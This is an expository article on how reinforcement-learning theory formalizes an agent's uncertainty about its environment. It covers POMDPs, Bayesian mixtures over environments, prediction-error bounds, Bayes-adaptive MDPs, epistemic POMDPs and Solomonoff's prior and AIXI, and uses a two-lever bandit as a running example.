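# How an Agent's Uncertainty About Its Environment Is Formalized

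## Agents, environments and what there is to be uncertain about

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on the inputs, or percepts, it has received so far, and its environment is whatever determines the next percept. Usually the agent does not know its environment, as when a robot enters an unfamiliar building or a program has to learn a video game from the screen alone. The standard way to formalize this ignorance is to list the environments the agent might be in, assign each a probability, and revise those probabilities as percepts arrive. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run. Much of the notation below comes from the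 literature on AIXI.

### The interaction loop

At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a robot as an example. The robot's actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

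Two functions describe the whole interaction. A policy π takes the history h and returns a probability for each possible next action, π(a | h). An environment ν takes the history and the action just chosen and returns a probability for each possible next percept, ν(e | h, a). Because h is the full history, the next percept may depend on something the agent did ten thousand steps ago. The only restriction is that percepts cannot depend on future actions.

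Put a policy into an environment and every history gets a probability. For two steps it is

π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

and longer histories simply add more factors. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, regroup this product into a policy part, which contains all the π factors, and an environment part, which contains all the ν factors. The regrouping matters once the agent wants to compare two candidate environments on the history it has lived through. The policy part is the same under both candidates, so it cancels, and only the percepts count as evidence.

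Aslanides (2016) makes a related point about notation in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents. The actions in ν(e | h, a) are inputs to the environment, which assigns them no probabilities, so the bar does not denote ordinary conditioning, although it looks the same. An agent in this model therefore learns nothing about the world from the mere fact that it chose one action over another.

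The model completely separates the agent from its environment, and Leike calls it dualistic for that reason. This separation is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but it is often false for real agents, whose hardware is part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise without the separation, illustrates the dualistic agent with Alexei, a very clever video-game player who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every candidate game in his head and work out exactly how each would respond to any sequence of button presses. The basic model makes the same assumption, so it cannot represent an agent that has the right hypothesis but cannot compute its consequences.

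### Value

Reward arrives at every step, and a sum over an unlimited future may be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount: pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and let each reward count γ times as much as the one before it. Kim and Lee define the return as

(1 − γ) · (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the next reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor in front keeps the return between 0 and 1 too. With γ = 0.9, everything more than 44 steps ahead makes up less than one hundredth of the total weight, so such an agent has an effective horizon of about 44 steps even though its life has no end.

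The value of a policy in an environment, given a history, is the expected return when the agent follows that policy from then on. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as (1 − γ) times the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value after the next percept. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value for every history. Leike points out that when the agent knows the true environment, the optimal policy is mathematically clear and the only difficulty is computing it. This problem is called planning. Reinforcement learning is harder because the agent has to learn what the environment is while acting in it.

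An optimal policy may not exist unless certain conditions hold. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an environment that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which the agent first presses a certain button. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better than pressing now, yet an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Leike rules out such cases by assuming finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a discount whose sum is finite. Under those conditions, every environment has a deterministic optimal policy.

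*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats the reward as a function of the history, the action and the new observation, rather than as part of the percept. The reward then expresses what the designer wants and need not be a signal from the environment. This makes little difference to how uncertainty is treated. If the agent can calculate its reward from what it has seen, it is uncertain about future reward only because it is uncertain about future actions and observations.

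### Kinds of environment

An environment is deterministic if it always gives one percept probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. If a deterministic hypothesis predicts one percept and the agent receives another, the hypothesis is ruled out. An unlikely percept lowers the agent's confidence in a stochastic hypothesis without ruling it out. Leike lists noise in the environment, noise in the sensors, and modelling errors as possible sources of the randomness. Modelling errors differ in kind from the other two, because a modeller who leaves out a cause and writes a probability in its place builds ignorance into the hypothesis itself. The formula for ν does not distinguish such a probability from one that describes noise.

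Most reinforcement-learning research studies environments much simpler than the general definition allows. The simplest is the bandit, which has no observations and in which the chance of each reward depends only on the latest action. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the next percept depends only on the latest action and the latest observation, which researchers call the state. Whether an environment is an MDP can depend on what counts as one percept. A single frame of an Atari game does not show which way the ball is moving, but Leike notes that most of these games become MDPs if four successive frames are treated as one percept.

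In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the state still sums up the past, but the agent cannot see it. Each action leads to a new hidden state, whose probability depends on the old state and the action. The agent receives a percept whose probability depends on the hidden state. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces the idea to Åström (1965) and Sondik (1971). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence.

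An agent in a known POMDP keeps a probability for each hidden state. These probabilities are called its belief, and the agent uses them to choose its actions. It can rely on the belief because, when the POMDP is known, the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future.

POMDPs with no limit on the number of states cover every environment, while those with a small number of states are a special case. Leike shows this by letting the state be the entire history, which trivially sums up the environment's past. Calling an environment "partially observable" in the general setting therefore tells us very little about it. The substantive assumptions concern other properties, such as how many states there are or whether the agent can always get back to where it was. The general model does not guarantee that the agent can get back. An environment may contain traps, and an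 agent that does not know the environment may not know where they are.

### Bayes' rule, entropy and mutual information

The tools for handling this kind of ignorance are old, and an example with a coin is enough to introduce them. Suppose someone hands you a coin from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half have heads on both sides.

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis after a toss. You multiply the hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescale so that the results sum to one. Suppose the coin is either double-headed or fair, with prior probability 1/2 each. After one head, the double-headed hypothesis has weight 0.5 × 1 and the fair one 0.5 × 0.5, so the probability of a double-headed coin rises to 2/3. After two heads it is 4/5. A single tail reduces it to zero, and no later evidence can raise it,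 because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. This is harmless if the hypothesis is false, but an agent that gives the truth probability zero can never recover from the mistake. Aslanides mentions an informal name for this predicament, "Bayes Hell". The usual precaution is to give every hypothesis on the list a positive prior, though this doesn't help with hypotheses that were left off the list.

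Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is, in bits, and equals −Σ p log₂ p summed over the possible outcomes. A toss of a coin you know to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin you know to be double-headed has an entropy of 0. Before the first toss, your uncertainty about which of the two coins you hold is also 1 bit if the two are equally likely. Lu and colleagues apply the same measure to whole environments. If an agent is about to play one of K known arcade games, its uncertainty about which one is at most log₂ K bits, no matter how unpredictable each game is during play.

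The mutual information between two unknowns is how much you can expect learning one to reduce the entropy of the other. One toss of the coin from the bag gives about 0.31 bits of information about which coin it is. The calculation gives the same result in the other direction. Your prediction for the toss, 3/4 heads, has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and knowing the coin would reduce that to 0.5 bits on average.

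The toss of a coin you already know to be fair is more uncertain than the toss of the coin from the bag (1 bit compared with 0.81), but you learn nothing about the coin from it. How unpredictable a percept is and how much the agent can learn from it are separate quantities, and an agent that confuses them will waste time observing noise it can't learn from.

### The next percept, the hidden state and the rule

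An agent in an unknown environment may be ignorant of several things at once. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, name three: the outcomes of its actions, the state it is in, and the dynamics of the environment.

A card player who knows the rules and can see every card on the table still does not know which card will come off the deck next, which is uncertainty about the next percept. The player may also not know what an opponent is holding, a fact about the present that the opponent's bets gradually reveal. A player who joins an unfamiliar table may not know which game the others are playing.

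A card player's uncertainties about the next card, the opponent's hand and the rules differ mostly in how long an answer stays useful. Seeing the next card answers one question, but the card after it raises another of the same kind. Knowing the opponent's hand helps until the next deal. Knowing the rules helps for as long as the player keeps playing, so an agent may benefit from putting effort into learning them early. Lu and colleagues call uncertainty about the rules epistemic, and they use aleatoric for the unpredictability of observations that remains even when the rules are known. For agents that choose some of their actions at random, they also include those choices as a source of uncertainty.

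Classical theory uses probability for the first two unknowns but not the third. A POMDP gives probabilities to outcomes and hidden states, but the methods for solving one start from a complete description of the dynamics. Lu and colleagues argue that traditional reinforcement learning frameworks in general use probability for observations and actions but not for the environment itself. They instead treat the environment as another random quantity, with prior probabilities that express what the designer believes before the agent starts.

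A well-known method uses the machinery of POMDPs to represent uncertainty about both the state and the dynamics. Katt and colleagues explain it in terms of counts. If the agent could see the states, it could learn the dynamics by counting how often each action in each state led to each result, and the counts would represent its knowledge of the dynamics. Because it cannot see the states, it is also uncertain about the counts. The method therefore adds the counts to the hidden state, alongside the physical state, and the agent keeps a belief over the pair. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, gives the general form, with one joint prior over the initial physical state and the rules by which states change and produce observations.

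The simpler case, where the agent sees the state but does not know the rule, works the same way. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns an MDP with unknown parameters into a POMDP by adding the parameters to the state. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) instead keeps the two separate in its notation. It takes a finite set of known MDPs, one of which is the real one, and describes the agent's situation by a physical state and an epistemic state. The agent sees the physical state, and the epistemic state is its current probability distribution over the candidate MDPs.

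A rule the agent does not know is mathematically a hidden state that never changes, so the same uncertainty can be described as uncertainty about the rule or about the state. Anyone who claims that ignorance of the rule is a special kind of ignorance has to account for this.

### A box with two levers

The rest of the discussion uses one small example. A box has two levers, A and B. Each pull pays either 1 or nothing, and the agent sees only the payment. Lever A pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent knows this. Lever B pays 1 with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. The setting was chosen before the first pull and never changes. The agent doesn't know which setting was chosen and considers both equally likely.

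In the terms above, the agent has two candidate environments. Both are stochastic, both are bandits, and they agree completely about lever A.

The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to lever A paying on the next pull. It assigns the same probability to lever B, because B's two possible settings average to 0.5. If the agent will pull only once, it has no reason to prefer either lever. But after a hundred pulls of A it would still assign 0.5 to the next payment, while after a hundred pulls of B its estimate would almost certainly be very close to 0.9 or 0.1. The agent's uncertainty about the two levers therefore differs in a way that the probability of the next payment does not show.

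One can use the hidden-state trick here too, replacing the two candidate environments with a single environment that contains a hidden switch. The switch is equally likely to start up or down, and it never moves. An agent with this description knows the rule of its environment and is uncertain only about its state, the position of the switch. It gives every sequence of payments the same probability as before, whichever levers it pulls.

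## A probability distribution over environments

The agent at the box with two levers has a weight for each candidate environment, and each candidate gives its own probabilities for the payments. To choose between the levers, the agent needs a single probability for each payment, which it gets by averaging the candidates' probabilities according to their weights. Researchers call the result the mixture environment and write it ξ, the Greek letter xi.

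### Averaging the hypotheses

Suppose the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. Write ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for the probability that hypothesis ν then gives to the whole sequence of percepts e₁…eₜ. It is the product of the ν factors, one for each step, and the double bar marks the actions as inputs. If w(ν) is the prior weight of ν, the mixture environment is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

where the sum runs over every ν in the hypothesis class, the set of environments to which the agent gives some weight. Leike uses this definition for any class whose members one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use it for an agent that sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor.

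The mixture averages the probabilities of whole sequences, which gives a different result from averaging each pull separately. Two wins in a row on lever B have probability 0.81 under one setting and 0.01 under the other, so their probability under the mixture is 0.41. An agent that averaged each pull separately would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mixture gives a higher figure because the first win is evidence that the second is likely. The pulls are independent under each hypothesis but dependent under the mixture, so the mixture of the two bandits is not itself a bandit.

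To predict one step ahead, divide the mixture's probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the shorter one. This gives

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

where w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν after the history h. The posterior weight equals the prior weight times the probability that ν gave to the percepts so far, divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the same rule as a running update:

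new weight = old weight · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

So a hypothesis gains weight when it gave the latest percept a higher probability than the mixture did.

Before the first pull of lever B, the mixture gives a win probability of 0.5. If the agent wins, the weight of the 0.9 hypothesis is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the weight of the other hypothesis falls to 0.1. The probability of another win is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which matches the sequence calculation, 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

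If the second pull loses instead, both weights return to 0.5. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 setting by nine and each loss divides them by nine, so only the number of wins minus the number of losses matters. Pulls of lever A leave the weights unchanged, because both hypotheses give the same probability to every payment from A.

### The value of a policy under the mixture

Since ξ is an environment, a policy has a value in it. That value is the posterior-weighted average of the policy's values under the separate hypotheses:

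V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h)

Here V(π, ν | h) is the value of policy π in environment ν after history h. The equation holds because a value is an expectation, and an expectation under a weighted average of distributions is the same weighted average of the separate expectations. The weights must be posterior probabilities because the values are conditional on h.

The policy of always pulling lever B is worth 0.9 under one setting and 0.1 under the other, so its value under the mixture is 0.5 at the start and 0.82 after one win. The same equation applies to a policy that switches levers based on past observations.

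The equation fails if the agent may use a different policy for each hypothesis. Someone who knew the setting of lever B would earn 0.9 per pull from B under the good setting and 0.5 per pull from A under the bad one, an average of 0.7. No policy can be worth 0.7 to the agent at the start, because it would have to pull B first in one environment and A first in the other before the agent has seen anything that distinguishes them. Leike therefore proves only that the best value under the mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values under the hypotheses.

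A policy with the highest value under ξ is Bayes-optimal. Leike notes that, with consistent discounting, an agent following such a policy has no reason to revise its plans, because the action it would have chosen in advance for a given history is still the one it prefers once that history has occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen emphasize that a policy that is optimal for ξ may not be optimal in the true environment. How well it performs there depends partly on how accurate ξ's predictions are.

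### A limit on the total prediction error

Call the true environment μ, and suppose it is in the hypothesis class with prior weight w(μ) > 0. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w(μ) times μ. Dropping all the others gives

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

This property is called dominance, and the main learning guarantee follows from it in a few lines. Divide μ by ξ and the ratio can never exceed 1/w(μ), whatever the percepts are. Take logarithms, then take the expectation over the histories that the agent's policy produces in the true environment:

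E[log(μ/ξ)] ≤ log(1/w(μ))

The left side is the relative entropy between the true environment μ and the mixture ξ. It measures how far ξ's predictions are from μ's, and it is zero only when the two agree. Both μ and ξ are products of one factor per step, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. Each term is the expected error of the mixture's next prediction, and none is negative. Their sum is therefore at most log(1/w(μ)) over any number of steps.

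The prior weight for the box is 1/2, so the total error is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). If the true setting of lever B is 0.9 and the agent keeps pulling B, the expected errors on the first three pulls are about 0.37, 0.15 and 0.08, so the expected errors on all later pulls add up to less than 0.1 nats. The same bound implies that the expected number of pulls with an error of at least 0.01 nats is at most 69.

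The limit grows slowly as the hypothesis class gets larger. With a million equally likely environments, it is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if the prior favours simple environments, the limit is small when the true environment is simple. Priors over all computable environments are based on this idea.

Leike gives a version for deterministic environments that is easier to picture. Suppose the agent always guesses the percept with the highest probability under the mixture. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual percept had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far at least halves. By dominance, that probability can never fall below w(μ). With a million equally likely candidates, it can halve at most 19 times without falling below one in a million, so the agent can never make more than 19 wrong guesses.

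In a stochastic environment, the number of mistakes has no such limit, because even someone who knew the true environment would keep making some. It makes more sense to count how many more mistakes the agent makes than that person. When there are two possible percepts and their true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least ε, Leike shows that the expected number of extra mistakes is at most the total relative entropy divided by ε. On lever B, ε is 0.4, so the agent can expect at most 0.69/0.4, or about 1.7, more mistakes than someone who knew the setting.

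Dominance also implies that the mixture's probabilities for all future events converge to the true ones with probability 1. This follows from a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Leike illustrates it with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If the hypothesis is true, the mixture's probability for it tends to 1, even though the agent has seen only finitely many ravens at any time. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the theorem does not require a stationary environment. The environment may change, or contain other agents that are learning, as long as one of the hypotheses describes how it changes.

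The bound limits the total error but not how late errors can occur. If two hypotheses agree for a million steps and then disagree, the agent cannot choose between them until those steps are over.

The proof also requires the prior to give the true environment positive weight. If lever B's probability of a win could be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent spread its prior evenly over that range, each exact value would have weight zero and the bound would be infinite. Leike notes that no agent can achieve convergence in the strong sense of Blackwell and Dubins for every possible value. The prediction for the next pull still converges if the agent uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a win as (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2).

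This argument gives no guarantee if the agent's class of environments leaves out the true one. The assumption that the class contains the true environment is called realizability, or a grain of truth, and it becomes hard to satisfy when the agent is part of the world it models.

### What the bound leaves out

The expectation in the proof is over histories produced by the agent's own policy, so the bound covers only the actions the agent takes. An agent that always pulls lever A has zero total prediction error, because both hypotheses give the correct probability for A. After a million pulls, its weight on the hypothesis that lever B is set to 0.9 is still exactly 0.5. If that hypothesis is true, the agent gives up an average of 0.4 per pull forever.

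Leike proves that the value of the agent's policy under the mixture converges to its value in the true environment. The agent may still be wrong about the value of other policies. If it underestimates the value of another policy, it may never try that policy and so never receive the percepts that would correct the estimate.

Planning with the mixture does not always solve this problem. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a 2015 result by Leike and Hutter that a Bayes-optimal policy may never become optimal in the true environment if, under the mixture, exploring is expected to lose too much reward. Whether pulling B is worth the reward the agent expects to give up depends on the prior and on how much the agent values later rewards.

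### The unknown environment as a hidden state

A hidden switch can replace the box's two candidate environments, and the same construction works for any mixture. One hypothesis ν is drawn with probability w(ν) before the first step, and its identity is the hidden part of the state. The probability of any sequence of percepts is then the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of w(ν) times the sequence's probability under ν, which is the definition of ξ. The agent's belief about the hidden part of the state is its posterior over hypotheses.

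*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) uses this equivalence, with a single hidden parameter that stays the same for several episodes. During training, a teacher policy receives this parameter, while the student policy receives only its observations and the history. The paper uses a teacher because a policy trained on rare rewards alone often needs an impractical amount of experience to learn to gather information.

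Planning is awkward when the agent cannot observe which environment it is in, but the agent does know its own posterior over the possibilities. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, usually credited to Michael Duff's 2002 work, therefore includes the posterior in the state. Each new state is a pair (s, b), where s is the visible physical state and b is the agent's current distribution over the environment's possible rules. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* calls this pair a hyper-state.

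*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a transition in two parts. When the agent takes action a in (s, b), the next physical state s′ comes from the posterior average

P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ)

where θ stands for one possible rule, and an integral replaces the sum if the rules form a continuous range. Once s′ has appeared, Bayes' rule fixes the new distribution b′ completely. The Bellman equation then takes its ordinary form, with the best value of (s, b) expressed through the best values of the pairs (s′, b′) that may follow.

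The box has no changing physical state, so its hyper-state is just the weight on the 0.9 setting. If the weight is 0.5, pulling B moves it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If the weight is 0.9, pulling B moves it to about 0.99 with probability 0.82 or back to 0.5 with probability 0.18. Pulling A does not change the weight. Averaged over the possible results, the weight after a pull always equals the weight before it, so the agent expects to learn something from B but cannot expect the weight to rise on average.

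The agent knows all the rules of this process because it knows its posterior and how payments will change it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that these known dynamics make the problem solvable in principle, and that the resulting actions are the best available relative to the agent's prior. This turns a learning problem into a planning problem, in which learning is represented as movement from one posterior to another.

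Some versions put the whole history into the state instead of the posterior. This gives the same behaviour because, as *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the history and the prior together determine the posterior. The posterior can be much more compact than the history. For example, ten pulls of lever B can produce 1,024 different payment records but only 11 different posteriors, one for each number of wins.

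Most problems are far larger than the box example. An agent that learns an MDP with ten states and four actions by counting transitions has 400 counts in its posterior, and every step changes one of them. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the exact Bellman equation as intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

### Why a policy can be optimal in training and fail afterwards

Bayesian reinforcement learning mostly used these constructions to study agents that keep learning while they act. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) instead applied them to an agent that trains on a limited set of situations and is then judged on a single episode in a situation it may never have seen.

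They illustrate the problem with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map or look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo. The robot can learn the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy in all of them. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that policy was worse in every training zoo.

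The map shows where the otters are, so the environment is fully observable in the usual sense, but the robot doesn't know how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty with an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, the process draws an MDP from the posterior after training and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent sees the ordinary state but not which MDP it is in. If the prior is correct, a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return at test time.

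One test of the idea used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. The agent sees one picture and keeps guessing its label until it is right, for at most 20 guesses, and each wrong guess loses one point. The agent learned from 10,000 pictures using DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The resulting policy always gave the same answer to the same picture. If its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of guesses and lost 20 points.

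Ghosh and colleagues compared DQN's policy with two others. One guessed at random after a wrong first answer, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely, so it could lose at most nine points. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on the test pictures. DQN had learned the right label for every training picture, so preparing for a wrong guess would not have improved its training score.

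When an agent has one guess at an image's label, the best guess is the most likely label, however uncertain that label is. If the agent can keep guessing after a wrong answer, its next guess should also depend on which labels are still plausible. The best policy under the posterior is then to guess by process of elimination.

If the agent cannot remember its earlier guesses, its best strategy is to guess at random, choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability it assigns to that label being correct. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two labels. It should choose the first label two thirds of the time, which leads to an average of 0.8 wrong guesses if there is no time limit. Choosing the labels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 would lead to an average of 1.0 wrong guesses, while an agent with a memory would average 0.2.

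The paper also shows that a policy can be optimal in almost every candidate environment and still do badly on average. In one construction, an action earns 1 per step in most environments and loses c per step in the rest. If the bad environments have a total probability of 0.01 and c is 200, always taking the action is optimal with probability 0.99, yet it loses an average of 1.01 per step. Choosing at random between the action and doing nothing halves that loss. A second construction has two equally likely environments and two risky actions, each of which earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other. An agent without memory does best on average by doing nothing, even though that is not optimal in either environment. A patient agent that could remember its rewards might do better by trying one action and switching to the other if it lost.

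An agent's randomness has to match what it is uncertain about, so adding randomness everywhere does not fix its policy. Ghosh and colleagues describe a branching maze whose exit is at either the far left or the far right. An agent without memory should choose a side at random at the entrance and then keep to it. If it also acts randomly at the later junctions, it will usually miss both possible exits.

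The practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for disagreeing with the combined policy. The experiments used four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, with 200 levels for training. In three of the games, LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels than PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and in the fourth it scored about the same. With only 50 training levels in the Maze game, PPO ended up worse than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not.

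These results support the diagnosis more than the approximation. Four samples are a crude substitute for a posterior, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, and LEEP's policies have no memory, so they cannot use a process of elimination. Training four policies without the penalty also improved on PPO, though by less, so some of the gain may come from combining policies rather than from anything specific to the epistemic POMDP.

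Later researchers applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats the posterior given the data as a distribution over the environments the agent may face, and plans for the agent's average return under that distribution. The paper classifies the epistemic POMDP as a Bayes-adaptive process that emphasizes test-time performance.

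*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) contrasts the epistemic POMDP with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent for a distribution of tasks. An epistemic POMDP assumes that only one environment exists and that the distribution describes the agent's ignorance of it. According to the paper, meta-learning methods therefore need modification before they can solve an epistemic POMDP. A designer who has data from only one environment has no other real tasks to train on and must construct the alternatives from the posterior.

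## A prior over every computable environment

The limit on total prediction error holds only if the hypothesis class contains the true environment, and a designer who knows little about that environment has no obvious class to choose. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964 for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence of symbols. His class contains every sequence a computer program can generate, and his prior gives more weight to those generated by shorter programs. Hutter's AIXI applies the same idea to an agent that acts. A prior that gives positive weight to every environment in such a class is called universal.

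### Programs as hypotheses

Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program and simulate any other computer. The version used here reads its program one bit at a time and never erases what it has printed. Now feed it the results of fair coin tosses instead of a program that someone has written. The tosses match a given 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024, and every additional bit halves that probability. Solomonoff's prior M gives each string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

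M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. Each program includes only the bits the machine needs to read to output x.

Suppose a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program have both reproduced the sequence so far but disagree about the next bit. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so M gives its prediction a much higher probability. If that prediction is wrong, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one remains.

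The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of a sequence or an environment is the length of its shortest program. A hypothesis of complexity K has a prior weight w of about 2^(−K), so the limit on total prediction error, log(1/w), is about K bits. If a 1,000-bit program generates the true sequence, a predictor that always guesses the more probable bit makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is. For random sources, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on how many more mistakes the predictor is expected to make than someone who knows the source. If that person would make E mistakes, the bound is on the order of √E.

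### AIXI

In the interactive version, the program receives the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Each environment ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and the weighted average of the environments is a universal mixture ξ. This mixture includes stochastic environments, although averaging over deterministic programs gives an equivalent mixture.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for this mixture. With two steps left and no discounting, it chooses the action a₁ that achieves

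max over a₁ of Σ ξ(e₁ | h, a₁) · [r₁ + max over a₂ of Σ ξ(e₂ | h, a₁, e₁, a₂) · r₂]

where the sums run over the possible percepts. The second action may depend on the first percept, so the calculation includes the value of learning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, point out that AIXI therefore needs no separate bonus for exploring. It explores when it expects the information to bring in more reward than it costs, and stops when it doesn't.

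### Programs that stop printing

Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Suppose a program prints 011 and then searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, printing its next symbol only when it finds one. Knowing whether this program ever prints a fourth symbol would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will print another symbol.

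A program that prints 011 and then nothing more contributes to the probability of 011 but not to that of 0110 or 0111. The probabilities of a string's possible continuations can therefore add up to less than the probability of the string. A probability assignment that allows this is a semimeasure, and the probability it leaves unassigned at a given step is the semimeasure loss. One can interpret the loss as the chance that the environment ends, or in some other way, without changing the mathematics of the prior.

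One could try to remove the programs that stop, but Leike and Hutter show that this makes the computational problem worse, because for at least one universal machine, no algorithm can approximate the resulting mixture even in the limit. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to one preserves the prediction guarantee, but no algorithm can approximate the rescaled prior from below, although one can do so for M. A designer could also admit only programs that print each symbol within a fixed time, but then the list would no longer contain every computable environment.

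### How far from computable

One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is.

Leike and Hutter show with a short argument that no algorithm can compute M exactly. If one could, a program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t), which tends to zero as t grows. But the sequence would be computable, so M would have to give it a fixed positive weight, and the probability of its first t bits could never fall below that weight.

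Predicting the next symbol requires dividing one value of M by another. The approximations of both values keep rising, so their ratio may go up or down. The predictions are still limit computable: an algorithm can produce a series of answers that converges to the right one, but we can't generally compute how close each answer is. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any useful model of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything that is not.

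AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not limit computable on at least one universal machine. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite amount of calculation can distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference. The original definition of value also counts rewards only in futures where percepts never stop, so evaluating an action requires knowing which programs run forever. Leike and Hutter solve the first problem by accepting any action within ε of the best, and the second by using the recursive Bellman form of value, which counts rewards received before percepts stop. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable.

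### The argument that the prior is objective

Genewein and colleagues describe the preference for simple environments as mathematically motivated, not arbitrary. If the prior really is objective, two designers who know nothing about an environment should start with essentially the same beliefs about it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An agent should give positive weight to every environment it might be in.
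2. Every environment it might be in is computable.
3. Before the agent has any evidence, simpler environments deserve more weight, and program length is the right measure of simplicity.
4. The choice of universal machine makes no important difference.

The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, since no evidence can raise a weight of zero. The second rests on the conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Genewein and colleagues say this conjecture is widely accepted, though not universally, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve incomputable physics. AIXI is also incomputable, so a world that contains an AIXI agent is not among the environments AIXI considers.

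The premise about simplicity is partly unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs and their weights cannot add up to more than 1, so all but finitely many must have very small weights. But this doesn't explain why the weight should halve with each additional bit of program length, or why length in one particular programming language should be the measure of simplicity.

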